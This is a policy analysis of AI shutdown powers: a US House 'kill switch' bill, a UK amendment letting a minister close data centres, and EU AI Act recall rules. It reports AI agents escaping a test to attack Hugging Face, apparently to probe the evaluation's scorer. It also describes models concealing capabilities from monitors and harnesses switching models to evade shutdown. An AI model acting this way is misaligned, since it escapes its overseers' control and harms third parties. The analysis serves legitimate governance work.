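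- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The examples of loss of control include a system that disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure, changes its own safety restrictions without permission or gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

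Only the second kind requires harm. Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes a power over models that put human life or the economy at risk, but a model that hides a fairly harmless ability from its monitor would also qualify. The Secretary could therefore give an order before anyone is hurt, but not on a prediction alone, because the incident must already have happened. Some supporters describe the bill more broadly. Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised it for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The phrase "credible risk" appears in the bill's requirements for what companies must be able to do, not in its conditions for when the Secretary may give an order.

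To count, an incident of any of the four kinds must also occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and developers could hardly do it if every bad result exposed the model to a shutdown order. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and Lieu's office notes that Anthropic's and Meta's models have also hacked other companies during cybersecurity testing. The exclusion could therefore cover much of what alarmed Congress over the summer.

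The bill requires red-teaming to take place "in a controlled environment", and an intrusion into another company's live systems does not happen in one. A government lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents escaped the test environment. OpenAI's lawyer would reply that the bill does not define "other structured testing" and that the evaluation was still running. The first argument is better, since a test on somebody who never agreed to it is hard to call structured. But a company could spend valuable days making the second. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence that ends the exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside the test.

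OpenAI might also have argued that its agents pursued the goal they were given. Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, takes roughly this view in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, where he describes "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it". But METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. OpenAI had asked for exploitation, but not for that purpose.

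The June jailbreak fits the bill's definition of a loss of control even less well. In a jailbreak, the user gets around the model's restrictions, but the model does not alter them or conceal anything. The government could argue that a criminal's purpose is "not a goal intended by the developer", but then every successful misuse of a model would be a loss of control. A jailbreak would also count once the model's unintended conduct had caused ten deaths or $100 million of damage, but Amazon's researchers found this one by testing, and nobody had reported any damage. The Secretary would probably have had no power under this bill to suspend Fable 5 in June. The bill leaves export-control law unchanged, so the Commerce Department could still send another letter.

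### The switch, the order and the appeal

CISA would have to require each covered company to keep the ability to stop a model from producing answers, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. CISA would also have to consider requiring a graduated set of measures, matched to how severe and immediate the risk is. These could include throttling the model, disabling one capability, suspending the service, or moving everything that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. An earlier version would be a forced downgrade for customers, but usually better than no model. The clause on emergency orders mentions only the four required abilities, but its wording ("may include") and its requirement that action be proportionate leave room for milder steps.

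Before giving an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto it, and no judge would review it first. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of how it ran), tell operators and users about the order as far as it could, and confirm to the department that it had obeyed, all as soon as practicable. Officials would check compliance through audits or inspections.

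The Secretary would also have to report to Congress on the incident and the reasons for the order, although the bill sets no deadline for the report. The bill does not set an expiry date for an order or specify what a company must prove to get its model back. A suspension could in principle last until the Secretary lifts it or a court sets it aside.

The company has 48 hours after the order arrives to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and if the Secretary doesn't respond in that time, the request is denied. The company also has 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review it. The bill does not prevent the court from suspending the order while it hears the case.

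This is much more procedure than Anthropic had in June, but only the company that receives the order can use it. The bill gives no appeal to customers such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the loss of Fable 5. It also exempts non-public information that companies give the department from freedom-of-information laws, so customers might never see the evidence.

The reporting rule seems too slow for an emergency power. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI learned of its agents' probable role on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 4 August, 24 days after the attack began. OpenAI went public much sooner, though the law would not have required it to.

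### What the fines would do

The department could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules, for example by having no working switch, and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It would have to give notice and offer a hearing first, and would take good faith into account. Minor violations that a company corrects within 30 days would not count.

These caps weigh very differently on a company at the revenue threshold and on one that earns $65 billion a year:

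| | Company earning $500 million a year | Company earning $65 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per day | $1.37 million | $178 million |
| $2 million fine, as a share of daily revenue | 146% | 1.1% |
| $20 million fine, as a share of daily revenue | about 15 times | 11% |

The smaller company would have to obey at once, even if it thought the order unlawful, because a month of fines could exceed its annual revenue. The larger company could treat the fine as an expense. A model that brings in more than $7.3 billion a year earns over $20 million a day, so its owner would lose more revenue by switching it off than it would pay in fines. Many customers would move to the company's other models, as some of Anthropic's did in June, which would reduce the lost revenue.

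If a company pays the penalty instead of complying, the bill would let the Secretary ask the Attorney General to sue for "appropriate relief", which could include a court order to comply. Executives would risk far more by defying that order than by paying a penalty. But a lawsuit takes time, and capping penalties at a percentage of revenue would give large companies a stronger reason to comply from the first day.

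### Whether a suspension takes property

The bill does not provide for compensation. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use, and forbids it to deprive anyone of property without due process of law. A company could cite either protection to challenge a shutdown order.

Due process usually requires a hearing first, but the Supreme Court has long allowed the government to act first in an emergency. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Court let inspectors seize and destroy food they believed to be rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards. *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981) is closer to the AI bill. The Court upheld a power to halt mining immediately where inspectors found imminent danger, partly because mine operators could get a prompt review.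 The mining law required an answer to a request for temporary relief within five days. The AI bill also sets a five-day limit but treats the Secretary's silence as a refusal, which a company would have good reason to challenge.

Compensation is harder to win. The government must almost always pay when it seizes property, but much less often when it restricts how the owner uses it. A shutdown order lets the developer keep the weights but forbids it to run them, which looks like a restriction. Under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), courts weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing and the character of the government's action.

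The closest precedent seems to be *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). During the Second World War, the government ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to more essential work. The Supreme Court refused compensation because the government had not occupied or used the mines. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court also held that a 32-month halt to building was not automatically a taking. A developer that lost a model for three weeks would start with a weak claim to compensation.

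The emergency exception further weakens the company's claim for compensation. The government generally owes nothing when it destroys property to prevent an imminent and greater disaster, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Caltex* (1952), a case about oil depots that the US Army blew up in Manila before Japanese troops arrived. In *TrinCo Investment Co. v. United States* (2013), a case about private timber that the Forest Service burned while fighting a wildfire, a federal appeals court limited the exception to actual emergencies with an imminent danger. An order to stop a model in the middle of an attack would very likely qualify, but an order against a model that had concealed a trivial ability might not. Even if the exception didn't apply, the company would still have to win under *Penn Central*.

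Customers are worse off than developers. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a buyer lost a valuable contract because the government requisitioned a steelmaker's output. The Court denied the buyer compensation because the government had taken the steel, not the contract. The freight broker would probably get nothing from the government either, and would depend on whatever refund its provider had promised.

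Congress could still choose to compensate operators and customers when an order turns out to have been unfounded, which would give officials a reason to be careful. But it might also make them hesitate in a real emergency. Paying the compensation from a fund separate from the department's budget would reduce that risk.

### The arguments for and against

Supporters of the bill, such as Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, argue first that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. This is true, but companies can mostly shut down the models they host already. Anthropic took two offline within five hours of receiving the June letter. A legal duty to keep a switch would matter more for a company with less orderly systems or a model that interfered with being shut down. The bill would help more in such cases if it required regular drills.

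Lieu's office also cites polling by the AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The bill provides for companies to have this capability and for the Secretary of Homeland Security to control it, which those voters do not necessarily support.

Another argument, a commercial one, is that customers will trust agents with more important work if somebody can stop them. As Mark Beall, the president of the AI Policy Network, puts it, "brakes are the reason cars go fast". Thierer fears that companies would meet the government's standard and stop there, a "false baseline of safety", when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. Neither offers evidence about AI. The bill's standards for carrying out a shutdown would be voluntary, which makes Thierer's fear less pressing but also makes the required switch less likely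 to work.

Thierer's comparison with drones is weaker. He blames years of American approvals and paperwork for China's dominance of the commercial drone market, but this bill requires no approval before a company releases a model. His point that American law does not govern Chinese systems is stronger. The definitions would cover a foreign company with enough revenue from hosted access, but enforcing a fine abroad would be difficult, and Chinese open-weight models fall outside the bill. Most of the burden would fall on a few large American companies.

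Thierer's most serious objection is that the power could be abused. People use these models to write, research and publish, so a power to switch them off is also a power over speech. He calls it "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". Reason cites a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which failed partly because of fears for free speech. A particularly suspect clause in the AI bill requires companies to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the service's own terms. The clause requires only that companies have this ability, and the power to give emergency orders still depends on an incident. But there is no obvious reason for a cabinet secretary to identify breaches of a company's terms of service.

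The sponsors can fairly answer that the government already switched off two models in June with no published reasons and hardly any procedure. A statute with defined incidents and a right to go to court is better than such a shutdown. Their answer would be much stronger if the bill also stopped the government from using export controls to switch off models.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The first objection is the weakest against this bill, since the Secretary decides and the company carries out the order. The other two are well founded. The bill does not make clear whether a "technology" is one model or many, and "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" could describe an ordinary software fault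 as well as a rebellion.

An order might also fail to stop the danger. Thierer thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion, and OpenAI took a week to identify its own agents, which supports his view. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) explain in *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that an official would first have to find out where the incident originates, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, and who controls that measure. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking their account may be enough, but stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several companies to act together. The bill lets the Secretary order only "the covered entity at issue" to act, so a network provider or a small data-centre company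 could refuse to help.

Even a quick order to the right developer might not stop an agent. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen explains that the program surrounding the model, known as the harness, can switch to another model. If OpenAI's model goes offline, the harness can send its requests to Anthropic's, and then to a Chinese one. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to work. This is overstated, because the replacement may be less capable and its provider can also block the agent. But the government might have to send orders to several companies at once.

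The bill would therefore be most useful in a fairly narrow case, where a large company hosts a dangerous model, everyone knows which model it is, and the company won't stop it. So far, companies have mostly stopped their own models when they understood the danger. The power is worth having in case one refuses, but it would do little to help people discover that something has gone wrong, which is a slower problem.

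### Rival bills and prospects

The closest Senate measure is the AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. It would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but leave its use to the developer rather than the government. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the mandate was open-ended and asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a delay. Kennedy's bill would prevent political misuse of the switch, but it would not help if a company refused to use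 it.

By contrast, the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Secretary could therefore act before any incident, including while a model is still in training. The bill would also create an under secretary for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess the companies. Those assessments would give an official some outside evidence before issuing an order, which the Kill Switch Act does not guarantee.

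In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed requiring developers to take reasonable precautions. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the negotiators were also considering a role for federal courts when the government wants to block a model's release. Companies could challenge the decision in court. Judges are slower than a cabinet secretary, but a release can usually wait because no customer depends on the model yet.

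Two other proposals are further from a shutdown power. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents, which might help find the culprit. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban "superintelligence" permanently. He also wants to create a cabinet department to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

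None of these measures has come close to becoming law. In mid-September Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of three Senate AI bills. President Trump said the same week that existing powers were adequate, which suggests he might not sign a new law. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) described the House bill as stalled, and reported that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had told a panel of experts to consider a kill switch for the state. The federal sponsors also disagree about whether Congress should override such state rules. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, while Lieu opposes any federal law that prevents states from setting stricter rules. On 19 November, Trahan proposed keeping state laws that protect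 people better.

By 26 November the Kill Switch Act, now numbered H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it isn't, the bill will lapse and he will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when his party will control the House and he will be a member of its leadership.

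## The British proposal to let a minister shut down data centres

Some British MPs want a Secretary of State to be able to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system inside it. The American bill would instead act on the company behind a model. The MPs tried to add the shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill that tightens security rules for services such as energy, transport, water and healthcare. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) sets out their addition, new clause 12.

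Alex Sobel, the Labour and Co-operative MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, tabled the clause. Seven Labour members, two Conservatives, one member of Plaid Cymru and an independent sponsored it. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, also backed it. In Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, the group's founder, Andrea Miotti, says the power would help if somebody were using British data centres for cyberattacks or developing "super-intelligent AI" in Britain. The clause as drafted may not cover either situation.

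### What would count as an emergency

The clause would only allow the power to be created through regulations. It says that regulations "may" confer the power, so a minister would first have to write them, and a government that disliked the idea could choose not to.

Under such regulations, the Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that a computer system on which essential services rely had suffered a security or operational compromise, that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to it, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. Reasonable grounds are a much lower standard than proof, which suits an emergency, but the clause does not require the minister to take expert advice. The AI system need not have acted on its own, so the test also covers a person who uses a model to break into a water company's computers. The compromise must already have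 happened, so a minister could not order a shutdown merely because testers had found a new model dangerous.

A "catastrophic risk" is one with a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to:

- large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services;
- significant damage to Britain's national security, defence or intelligence capabilities;
- severe, large-scale harm to human life.

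In Hansard (2026), the official record of parliamentary debates, the Labour MP Melanie Ward equates this with the most serious level in the national risk register, the government's published assessment of threats to the country. But the clause has its own definition and doesn't mention the register. Its threshold is lower than "catastrophic" suggests, because contributing to a large disruption is enough and the clause sets no minimum for deaths or damage.

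The main weakness is the definition of which AI systems count. The clause covers a system only if somebody has made it available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom, or to providers of essential services. A criminal gang that runs its own copy of a model on rented servers hasn't made it available to anyone, nor has a developer that is still training a system. On a plain reading, the minister could stop a popular chatbot that somebody had misused, but not the gang's private agent or an unreleased superintelligence. The government could argue that the gang's copy is the same "AI system" as the public model, but that argument wouldn't apply to an unreleased system. Deleting the definition would solve the problem.

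### What operators would have to do

The regulations would have to make operators of data centres used for AI install the equipment needed to carry out an order, maintain a secure channel for receiving orders from the Secretary of State, and hold regular emergency exercises. The exercises are the most useful part of the clause, and the American bill has no equivalent. An operator that cannot quickly find one customer's machines among thousands may discover this in a drill rather than during an attack.

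The secure channel would attract attackers. The clause leaves open whether an order would go to a duty manager or straight to the switches. A direct connection would be faster, but anyone who broke into it could turn off every connected data centre at once. Having a duty manager confirm the order by telephone would add a few minutes but remove much of that risk. The danger to data centres is real. An opposition speaker in the Commons said that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had apparently targeted Amazon's sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain earlier in the year.

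An operator that failed to meet these requirements would commit an offence. The regulations could let the Secretary of State, or somebody the minister designates, close the premises or turn off systems if they reasonably believed that an operator had committed the offence or might be about to. This enforcement power does not depend on an emergency. Read literally, it would let a minister close a data centre because its operator had missed an exercise.

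### Review, compensation and restart

Ward told the Commons that any operator that received a direction would have an immediate right to a High Court review. The text is less generous. It attaches some safeguards to the emergency direction and others to the enforcement power:

| | Emergency direction to shut down | Enforcement against an operator |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | The three-part emergency test | A suspected offence |
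| Report to Parliament within seven days | Required | Not required |
| Written reasons to the operator | Not required | Required as soon as reasonably practicable |
| Right to apply to the High Court under the clause | None stated | Yes |
| Compensation under the clause | None stated | If the court orders it |

An operator that obeyed a mistaken direction would therefore have weaker rights than one that refused and had its premises closed. It could still seek judicial review, the ordinary way to challenge a minister's decision in England, but courts rarely award damages in such cases. The sponsors probably meant the High Court to hear both kinds of case, and a short amendment would achieve this.

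The court would otherwise have wide powers to confirm, vary or cancel the requirements, add new ones or order compensation. The clause does not specify how the court should calculate compensation, or whether an operator must show that the minister was wrong. It also does not mention the data centre's customers, who usually have the most to lose.

Parliament would get the direction and the reasons for it within seven days, and the minister would have to try to arrange a debate in each House. Neither House would have to approve the direction, which would have no expiry date. Before a data centre could reopen, its operator would have to report on the incident and take measures to prevent another. The clause doesn't specify who decides whether those measures are good enough, leaving that to the regulations.

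### What changes when the switch is at the building

A data-centre operator can stop a model without help from its developer. This matters if the developer is abroad, refuses to cooperate or has lost control of the model, as happens when a British firm downloads and alters a Chinese open-weight model. The operator also controls the backup generators, so it can cut power to machines that would keep running if the grid failed.

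How precisely a data centre's operator can carry out a shutdown depends on the kind of data centre. A cloud company owns the servers and can usually stop one customer's programs. Many other operators only rent out space, power and cooling to companies that bring their own servers. Such an operator can disconnect a customer's machines but generally can't see what those machines are doing.

One tenant of a hypothetical data centre of this second kind, in west London, runs the ordering system through which thirty hospitals get dialysis supplies. Another sells AI agents to thousands of British customers, using an open-weight model that it has altered. The agents break into the control systems of an electricity network, and the minister orders the operator to shut down the AI service. Staff unplug the network cables from that tenant's machines, which stops the attack, keeps the logs intact for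 investigators and lets the hospitals' ordering system run without interruption.

Now suppose the AI company rents its servers through a reseller, and the operator cannot tell which machines the company is using, so the minister has the whole building shut down. If the hospital supplier has a second site, it may be back online within minutes. If not, the hospitals have to order by telephone, and some may postpone treatment. The supplier has done nothing wrong, but the clause gives it no right to appeal or claim compensation. It also can't use the building again until the operator has dealt with a fault in somebody else's software.

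The shutdown may not stop the attack. Companies often keep a standby copy of an important service in another country, and traffic can switch to it automatically. If the AI company has such a copy in Frankfurt, its agents could resume the attack while the hospitals are still without their ordering system. British network companies could try to block the connection, but the minister's emergency power would cover only data centres and the AI systems in them.

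The damage to other tenants could be much greater at a large cloud site. In Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, cites an estimate that Amazon and Microsoft together hold 70 to 80 per cent of the public cloud market. Closing one of their data centres could cause the large-scale disruption to essential services that the clause is supposed to prevent. Ward said the clause included proportionality, but nothing in it requires the minister to choose the narrowest shutdown that would work. Human rights law would impose some limit, because it protects property from disproportionate interference. An explicit rule would still be far more useful to an official who had only an hour to decide.

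### The Commons debate of 16 June

The Commons debated the clause four days after the American order against Anthropic. Ward cited the order as evidence of how seriously the US government took the danger. She argued that Britain needed to be able to switch off such systems, "but currently we cannot". She also thought the switches would cost very little compared with a major cyberattack. That is plausible for the equipment, since operators can already disconnect their customers, but it leaves out the cost of closing a busy data centre by mistake.

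Another MP supported last-resort powers over data centres and recalled the 2020 attack on Redcar and Cleveland council, which left about 135,000 residents without online services and cost more than £10 million. The attack shows the harm a cyberattack can do, but it is a poor argument for this clause because the MP attributed it to a Russian criminal group, and shutting down a British data centre would not stop computers in Russia.

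Kanishka Narayan, the minister responding for the government, said the bill already dealt with the problem. According to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill* (2026), he pointed to a power to direct regulated organisations when an actual or threatened compromise of their systems creates a risk to national security. The government could use it, for instance, to make an organisation "cease using and isolate an AI model". He called these powers a backstop and agreed to meet Sobel and Ward.

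Narayan's power is broader than Sobel's in one respect, because a threat is enough to trigger it. It also allows milder measures. Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025) lists closer monitoring and the separation of high-risk networks as examples. But the power mainly protects the victim of an attack. If an AI system attacks an electricity company, the minister can tell the company to disconnect the AI system. It is less clear that the minister could order the data centre hosting the AI system to act, because the data centre's own systems may be working properly. The power also doesn't include the exercises and equipment that Sobel wanted.

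The bill's ordinary duties would cover only medium and large data centres that serve other companies, and very large ones that a company runs for itself, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). A harmful model could run in a smaller data centre that these duties wouldn't cover. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron later proposed letting Ofcom, the communications regulator, bring a data centre of any size under the bill if an incident there could seriously affect the country, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

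Scrutiny would also be looser than under Sobel's clause. TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) quotes a ministerial letter saying that the government would by default lay copies of its directions before Parliament, except where national security makes this impossible. A direction to isolate an AI model could easily fall under that exception.

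The power Narayan relied on was in the same bill, so it was not yet law. In response to a different amendment, about foreign-made communications parts, he also listed investment screening under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, security requirements for telecoms and data, and the Procurement Act 2023. Such powers can keep a risky supplier out of a British network, but they are not designed to stop a running system within the hour.

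Britain has a general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, under which ministers can make temporary regulations and even confiscate property. The regulations lapse after 30 days at most, or seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament if both Houses have not approved them. A government could probably use this law to close a data centre in a serious enough emergency, but it would have to improvise because no operator would have prepared for the order.

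MPs never voted on new clause 12. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three amendments they did vote on that day, which concerned digital sovereignty, hostile states and sharing information with foreign authorities. All three failed, and the bill then passed its third reading without a vote.

### The House of Lords and the government's own clause

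Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, took up the idea in the Lords with an amendment that would also give ministers emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that he called it a "vital safety net" for use only as a last resort, to "halt a runaway system before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure". This aim goes further than Sobel's clause, which applies only after a compromise has happened. By September, when the press reported the amendment, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a runaway system seemed less remote.

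Mark Boost, the head of the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the proposal. But in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, he said that Britain's reliance on foreign providers already gives them "an effective kill switch" over its infrastructure. He has a commercial interest in this argument because Civo sells a British alternative, but he is right that the power to shut systems down does not let a minister keep a foreign supplier's systems running.

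Another peer, Lord Tarassenko, sought statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. These could make a shutdown power safer, because someone with expertise has to establish whether an AI system is causing the problem before a minister shuts down a data centre.

On 19 October the government responded to the pressure for AI rules with its own amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, its purpose is to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes much broader powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise companies that do not comply. Neither article mentions a power to shut anything down.

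The amendment could still apply to a model's developer indirectly. Smith explains that if an energy company or data centre uses a model, its developer could count as a "critical supplier" under the bill. The developer might then become one of the regulated organisations that a minister can direct on national security grounds. This would move Britain closer to the American approach of giving orders to the company, although enforcing them against a developer in California or China would be difficult.

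Smith objects that Parliament would have very little time to examine such a wide power, and that regulation already delays British access to new models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. That figure alone does not show that regulation was the cause. Her first objection is more convincing, because the government introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments.

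Sobel has planned a separate AI Security Bill, also with ControlAI's support, which would in effect halt the development of superintelligent AI in Britain. Without government backing, it has little chance of becoming law. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had reached its report stage in the Lords by the autumn, and Parliament was due to debate the government's AI clause on 26 October. If the clause passes, ministers intend to consult the industry and write further regulations before the detailed rules take effect.

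## The EU AI Act's powers to correct, restrict and recall

The European Union already has powers like those American and British legislators are still debating. The European Commission, the EU's executive, began enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can now require a developer to change a model, restrict it or take it off the European market.

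The EU modelled the Act on its safety laws for goods such as toys and lifts. Under those laws, a manufacturer checks a product before selling it, and national inspectors, called market surveillance authorities, can later order the manufacturer to repair it or take it back. Unlike a toymaker, who has little control over a toy once somebody has bought it, the provider of a hosted model still runs it for every customer, so an order to the provider can change or end a service that thousands of businesses use.

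### Withdrawal and recall

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines withdrawal as any measure meant to keep an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. It defines recall as any measure meant to return a system from its deployers to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system for more than personal purposes.

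A withdrawal stops new supply, while a recall also affects existing customers. The provider of a hosted model could withdraw it by refusing new accounts and recall it by closing existing ones.

Both definitions refer to AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. The Act also lets the Commission have a model recalled, but does not define recall for models. The Commission would presumably apply the definition for systems, though a developer whose customers hold their own copies could dispute how much it has to do. The definitions also require only that a measure aim at its result, not achieve it, so a recall can be lawful and complete even if some copies stay in use.

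### What the Commission can require of a model's developer

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build products on it. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". Under the legal definition in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, this risk is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on these models. The impact comes from the models' reach or from their actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. The Act presumes a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

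*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate any general-purpose model if the developer's documents are not enough to determine whether it complies, or to investigate the systemic risks of the most capable models. A procedural regulation from July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, lets the evaluators ask for the weights, the hosting infrastructure and every kind of access that the developer's own staff have. They can also make the developer turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators tested.

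The European Commission's *Article 93* then allows it to request three kinds of measure:

- compliance with the general duties on matters such as documentation and copyright;
- mitigation, where an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk";
- restriction of the model's supply, withdrawal or recall.

The article requires a prior evaluation only for mitigation measures. A recall, the most drastic measure, need only be "necessary and appropriate". But EU law requires the Commission's measures to be proportionate, so it could hardly recall a model over late paperwork, and a court would probably expect it to explain why a milder measure would not have worked.

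Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, a developer that ignores a request from the European Commission risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company earning $65 billion a year, the maximum is $1.95 billion. The top daily fine under the American AI Kill Switch Act would take over three months to reach that amount. But the Commission can't turn the model off itself, and Article 101 doesn't clearly provide for a daily penalty that grows until the company obeys.

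A mitigation can easily amount to a forced upgrade. The Commission could have the developer add a filter, disconnect a tool or retrain the weights, and every customer of the hosted model would get the altered version. Customers might notice effects like those of Fable 5's new classifier, which blocked more harmless coding requests. The developer can also offer changes during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Customers have no part in the talks and would have to accept whatever the two sides agreed.

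### From a serious concern to a recall

Suppose an American company hosts a model called Larch, which 4,000 European businesses use. The Commission has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. In January 2028 the panel warns the AI Office that Larch helps people take over the control systems of waterworks. In the ordinary procedure, the case could go through these steps:

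| Step | What the law requires of the Commission | Deadlines and the company's rights |
|---|---|---|
| Alert from the panel | Inform the board of member states before using its powers | No fixed deadline |
| Request for information | State the legal basis, the purpose and what it wants to know | The Commission sets the deadline |
| Evaluation | Consult the board; specify the access it needs | The Commission sets the deadline; the company may object to an outside expert who is not independent |
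| Mitigation | Show a serious and substantiated concern | Normally at least 10 working days to comment |
| Recall | Show that it is necessary and appropriate | Normally at least 10 working days to comment |
| Fine for refusing | Send preliminary findings; show intent or negligence | At least 21 days to reply; access to the file; review by the EU courts |

The 10 working days come from Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* explains that the Act gives developers the procedural rights in that article. Under it, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure, explain how to appeal and normally hear the company first. In urgent cases, the authority can act at once, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

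In the Larch case, the evaluators confirm the danger in March, and the company adds a filter in April. By May the evaluators have found a way around the filter. The Commission proposes a recall, considers the company's comments and has Larch taken off the European market in June. The two comment periods take only about four weeks in total. The evaluation takes much longer and has no maximum length.

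The recall covers only the EU. Larch keeps running in the United States, and an attacker there could still use it against a European waterworks. The company can ask the EU's General Court to annul the recall, but the recall stays in force meanwhile unless the court suspends it. If the company refuses to comply, the Commission has to begin separate proceedings to fine it. The company can then reply in up to 50 pages and see the documents the findings are based on. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

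### Businesses that built on the model

If the imaginary freight broker were in Rotterdam and used Larch, a recall would take away its booking assistant and cut off Larch's other customers too. The developer, not the broker, has the right to be heard before a recall. The broker could challenge the decision in court, but someone who did not receive the decision must usually show that it affects them directly and individually, which is difficult for one of 4,000 customers.

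The Act does give such businesses a way to complain. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a channel for companies that build on somebody else's model and suspect its developer of breaking the rules. If a complaint leads to proceedings for a fine, the Commission must let the complainant comment before it drops them. The broker would have no such right before the Commission recalled the model.

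The Act also provides no compensation for customers. To get damages from the Commission, the broker would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of EU law, which is a high standard. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system until somebody proves it complies could hurt a business more than a fine.

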